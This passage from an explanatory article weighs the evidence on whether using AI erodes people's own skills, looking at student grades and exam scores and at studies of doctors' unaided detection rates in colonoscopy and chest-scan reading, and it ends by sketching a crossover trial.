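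If the teacher responds by cutting homework to 30% of the grade, the average drops to 69.6. Transcripts would show a fall of almost 10 points in one year, even though the students' homework and exam scores are the same as the year before.

A stable average can hide the same problem. If a course redesign cancels the boost from AI, grades stay at 76 while exam scores fall by 10 points. The small effects in the Midwest therefore don't show that students know as much as they used to.

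Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also examined whether grades still identify the same students as strong. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 SAT points predicted a grade 0.21 points higher within the same course. That link has since weakened in general, but not detectably more in courses open to AI. This is mildly reassuring about using grades to rank students, but it is little evidence about their skill, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone in a course learned less by the same amount.

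Hausman and colleagues looked for a loss of skill in students' later courses. They compared second-year students who had taken introductory courses open to AI after ChatGPT's release with similar students from before it. In advanced courses that were also open to AI, the newer students scored about 0.9 points higher. In advanced courses that weren't, they scored 9.2 points lower in the first comparison, but nearly all of that gap came from differences between the courses. When the team adjusted for course characteristics and compared students with themselves, the gap shrank to 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. The team concludes that early experience with AI may undermine unaided skill, but its adjusted estimate only weakly supports this.

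### A loss that randomized withholding misses

Changes in teaching create a further problem, even with a perfect unaided test and a perfect randomized trial. In the university example, AI users score 66 on the unaided test instead of the 70 they would have scored if they had not used AI.

Now suppose AI also changes the teaching. Teachers no longer trust homework and set less of it, for example, and this costs every student 1 point, including those who never touch a chatbot:

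| Group | If AI didn't exist | With AI, same teaching | With AI, changed teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 70 | 66 | 65 |
| Would-be users denied AI in a trial | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Non-users | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| Today's whole cohort, with no trial | 67 | 65 | 64 |

A trial that randomly withholds AI from some of the students who want it still finds a loss of 4 points, because $65 - 69 = -4$. But users have lost 5 points compared with a world without AI. The trial can't detect the other point, which is a spillover, because the students denied AI have the same teachers as everyone else. Non-users have also lost 1 point, and the trial doesn't include them.

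Difference-in-differences also misses any decline that both groups share. With the same earlier averages of 73 for likely adopters and 67 for the rest, the estimate is still $(65 - 73) - (63 - 67) = -4$. Comparing courses instead of students doesn't help if teaching has become worse in all of them. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an effect that AI has on both kinds of course.

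Withholding AI from whole universities could reveal the spillover if those universities kept their old way of teaching. That would have been easier to arrange in 2022. Once textbooks, schools and teachers' habits have adapted to AI everywhere, banning chatbots at a university doesn't restore the old conditions, so only a comparison with people from before AI can include the full loss.

Today's cohort averages 64 and the earlier one averaged 70, a fall of 6 points. As before, 3 of these have nothing to do with AI and 2 are the users' direct loss averaged over the whole cohort. The last one is the spillover. We know this only because the example was built that way. A real university would observe the 6, could learn the 2 from a trial and a survey of how many students use AI, and would have to estimate the rest:

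| Assumed fall unrelated to AI | Total effect of AI on the cohort's average | Part due to changed teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |

If the university overestimates the unrelated fall in scores by 1 point, the estimated spillover disappears, and if it overestimates the fall by 2, the changed teaching appears to have helped. Scores from many earlier cohorts would show how much the average normally drifts. But the last few cohorts before ChatGPT studied through the pandemic, so the university would have to guess how much that disruption still affects today's students.

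## Doctors compared with their own performance before AI

Researchers can avoid differences between one year's students and the next by following the same people from before they had AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 Polish doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen.

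The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It partly measures judgment, because the doctor has to keep searching and recognize what appears on the screen. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. After the clinics introduced the AI tool, the doctors' rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

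### Why only procedures without AI count

The four clinics introduced AI in November and December 2021 as part of a randomized trial. From then on, the system turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared about three months before the introduction with about three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. They also left out any doctor who hadn't worked in both periods. The remaining 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

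| Period | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The test of skill uses only the first two rows, because the third measures the doctors' performance with AI, which could stay level while their own ability declined.

In the third row, the direction of the difference depends on the baseline. The doctors' detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than on their own AI-off days but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance.

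Budzyń and colleagues infer from this that doctors in randomized trials of AI may already have become worse at working without it. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the doctors' unaided rate had already fallen by 6 points, AI's advantage over doctors who had never used it would be only about 2 points. This is an extreme case because it assumes that AI caused the entire decline in the Polish study and that the same decline occurred in every trial.

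### The same doctors with different patients

Using the same doctors removes stable differences in skill, but the detection rate also depends on the patients:

$$\text{detection rate} = \text{share of patients with an adenoma} \times \text{share of those in whom the doctor finds one}$$

If 40% of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds one in 70% of those patients, the detection rate is 28%. The rate drops to 22% if the doctor finds one in only 55% of them, or if the doctor still finds one in 70% but only about 31% of patients have an adenoma.

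Sorting patients between rooms can have this effect even if the hospital's patients as a whole stay the same. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 40% of older patients and 16% of younger ones, and that AI makes no difference to anyone's performance. (In the Polish data, the rates were 36% for patients aged 60 or over and 15% for younger ones.) After AI arrives, the hospital sends three quarters of its older patients to the AI rooms because they seem likelier to benefit:

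| Procedures | Older patients | Younger patients | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 500 | 500 | 28% |
| After, rooms without AI | 125 | 375 | 22% |
| After, rooms with AI | 375 | 125 | 34% |

The unaided rate falls by 6 points and the results in rooms with AI look impressive, even though no doctor has lost any skill and the software has had no effect.

Patients probably weren't sorted this way in Poland. The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors couldn't choose it for particular patients, though staff who knew the AI days could have booked patients accordingly. The overall rate also limits how much sorting could explain, because sorting moves adenomas from one room to another without changing the total. That is why the hospital in the example still has an overall rate of 28%. In Poland, the rate across all procedures after AI was introduced was 24.0%. Unless AI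 made doctors miss more adenomas while it was on, sorting can account for at most 1.6 of the 6 points.

The rest must come from the doctors, from differences in the patients that winter, or from chance. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics could take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. Among patients examined without AI, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it.

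Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and allowed for differences between doctors. The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI exposure with these adjustments and 30% lower without them. But for age, they only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 or older, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before AI and 40% afterwards. If people from the waiting list were healthier in ways that the records didn't capture, the adjustments wouldn't account for it.

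### Workload, winter and five doctors

The clinics also seem to have become busier, since the study includes 795 procedures from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check whether doctors were rushing because they had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back.

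It isn't certain that the workload nearly doubled, though. The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures from before AI. Such similar totals would be unlikely if each clinic had supplied every eligible procedure from about three months, as the paper describes. A target of 200 per clinic would explain the similarity, but then the total of 795 wouldn't measure how busy the clinics had been. Someone with access to the appointment books could check this quickly.

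The first period also covers autumn and the second mostly winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists season as a possible explanation, along with changes in patients and general trends over time. Similar Polish clinics without AI would have been a useful second baseline, since the suspension of screening affected them too. If their rate had fallen from 28% to 25% that winter, AI could account for only 3 of the 6 points.

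The decline varied by clinic. Detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic with the highest rate before AI, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the clinic with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the highest rate fell furthest, but not why the average fell, unless the four clinics' combined rate was also unusually high by chance in the autumn before AI.

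The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two thirds of the total decline. Anything else that changed for those five doctors, such as their shifts or patients, could therefore explain most of the result.

### Critics and the authors' reply

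*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published objections. One is that two other outcomes didn't significantly decline, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weak. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. The detection rate fell by about the same proportion, but the average varies more by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the data fit anything from a fall by half to a rise by half.

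Osmani also questions whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that if a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and argue that it becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

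In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials. They also describe it as showing reduced performance after AI was withdrawn, which is misleading because the doctors were still using AI on other days. The study measured the unaided work of current AI users and did not test how they would perform after some months without AI.

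### Later studies in Norway and Japan, and of chest scans

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth) of at least 5 millimeters. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

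*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* keeps both the doctors and the cases the same. Three radiologists stopped using AI after about 26 months and reread 980 chest scans that they had reported before they had AI. They reread the scans again after three months without it. The study counts scans with at least one reported nodule, a small spot in the lung.

| Doctors | When they worked without AI | Rate before AI | Later rate without AI |
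|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Polish endoscopists | Between days with AI | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced Norwegian endoscopists | After the AI phase | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced Norwegian endoscopists | After the AI phase | 31.9% | 36.3% |
| 3 radiologists | Just after stopping AI | 37.8% | 26.5% |
| 3 radiologists | After three months without it | 37.8% | 43.2% |

The rates count different things, so only the changes within each row are informative. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because doctors who are used to AI search less carefully without it but recover within months. The experienced Norwegian doctors' last phase came on average about four months after their AI phase, so a brief dip could have passed unnoticed.

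But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, and in the radiology study most of the change was in nodules of 5 millimeters or less. If inattention mainly causes doctors to miss small abnormalities, the Norwegian study would not have detected that effect.

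The less experienced Norwegians seem to have improved by 4.4 points, but most of this comes from changes in how much of the work each doctor did. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. If every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase, the change in their shares of the work would have raised the group's average to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues, whose model allows for differences between doctors, accordingly found almost no change. Comparing a group with its own earlier average can therefore mislead if some members later do less of the work.

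The readings in the radiology study are hard to compare because the first were ordinary clinical reports, which may leave out tiny nodules, while the later ones were done for research from the images alone. Nobody established which nodules were real, so the final 43.2% could include more false alarms. The two rereadings are more alike, but the radiologists had seen the scans just three months before the second one. Radiologists who had never used AI could have reread their own old scans on the same schedule to show how much the results change from rereading alone.

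*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it, and found no decline in unaided detection over time. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

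The matching may not have made the patients alike either. Henry and East (2026) noticed in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI may distract them with trivial growths. Okumura's team replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. These were large growths that doctors were unlikely to miss, so the team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are the more likely cause.

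That is a sensible defense of the AI, but it weakens the evidence on skill. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, the reverse of the sorting in the invented hospital, the unaided detection rate could be too high. This could hide a decline in skill only if the sorting had increased over the three years.

None of these later studies randomized which doctors got AI. They make a large, permanent loss of skill look less likely, but they don't rule out a temporary one. The Polish finding remains the only direct evidence of clinician deskilling that *Augmentation or erosion?* found in its search.

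### A trial that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. For example, a hospital network could give half of its doctors AI for six months while the other half worked without it, then swap the groups.

Every doctor would take unaided tests at the start, at fixed points during each period, and again a few weeks after losing AI. One test could use recorded colonoscopies in which experts had already located every adenoma. Each round would use different recordings of equal difficulty, so that the cases were comparable and nobody could do better by remembering the answers. But recordings test only whether doctors recognize a growth, not whether they steer the camera to it. The trial would also need days of ordinary work without AI. It would randomly assign patients to days and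 doctors, and record withdrawal times. Comparing how much each group's detection rate changed on those days, as in difference-in-differences, would remove the effects of the season and the waiting list.

Doctors who had AI first may still be affected by it during their months without it, which would violate the assumption Holland calls causal transience. The cleanest estimate therefore comes from the first six months, before the swap. The second six months would show how quickly the doctors who had AI first recover.

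Such a trial would need about 810 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall to 25%. The real requirement is higher because these figures ignore that procedures by the same doctor are more alike than procedures by different doctors.

Random assignment is even more important for trainees. They are supposed to improve, so their past performance is a poor guide to how they would have done without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomized trials and finds that these endoscopists detect more adenomas while using AI. Its priority for future research is how training with AI affects later unaided performance.
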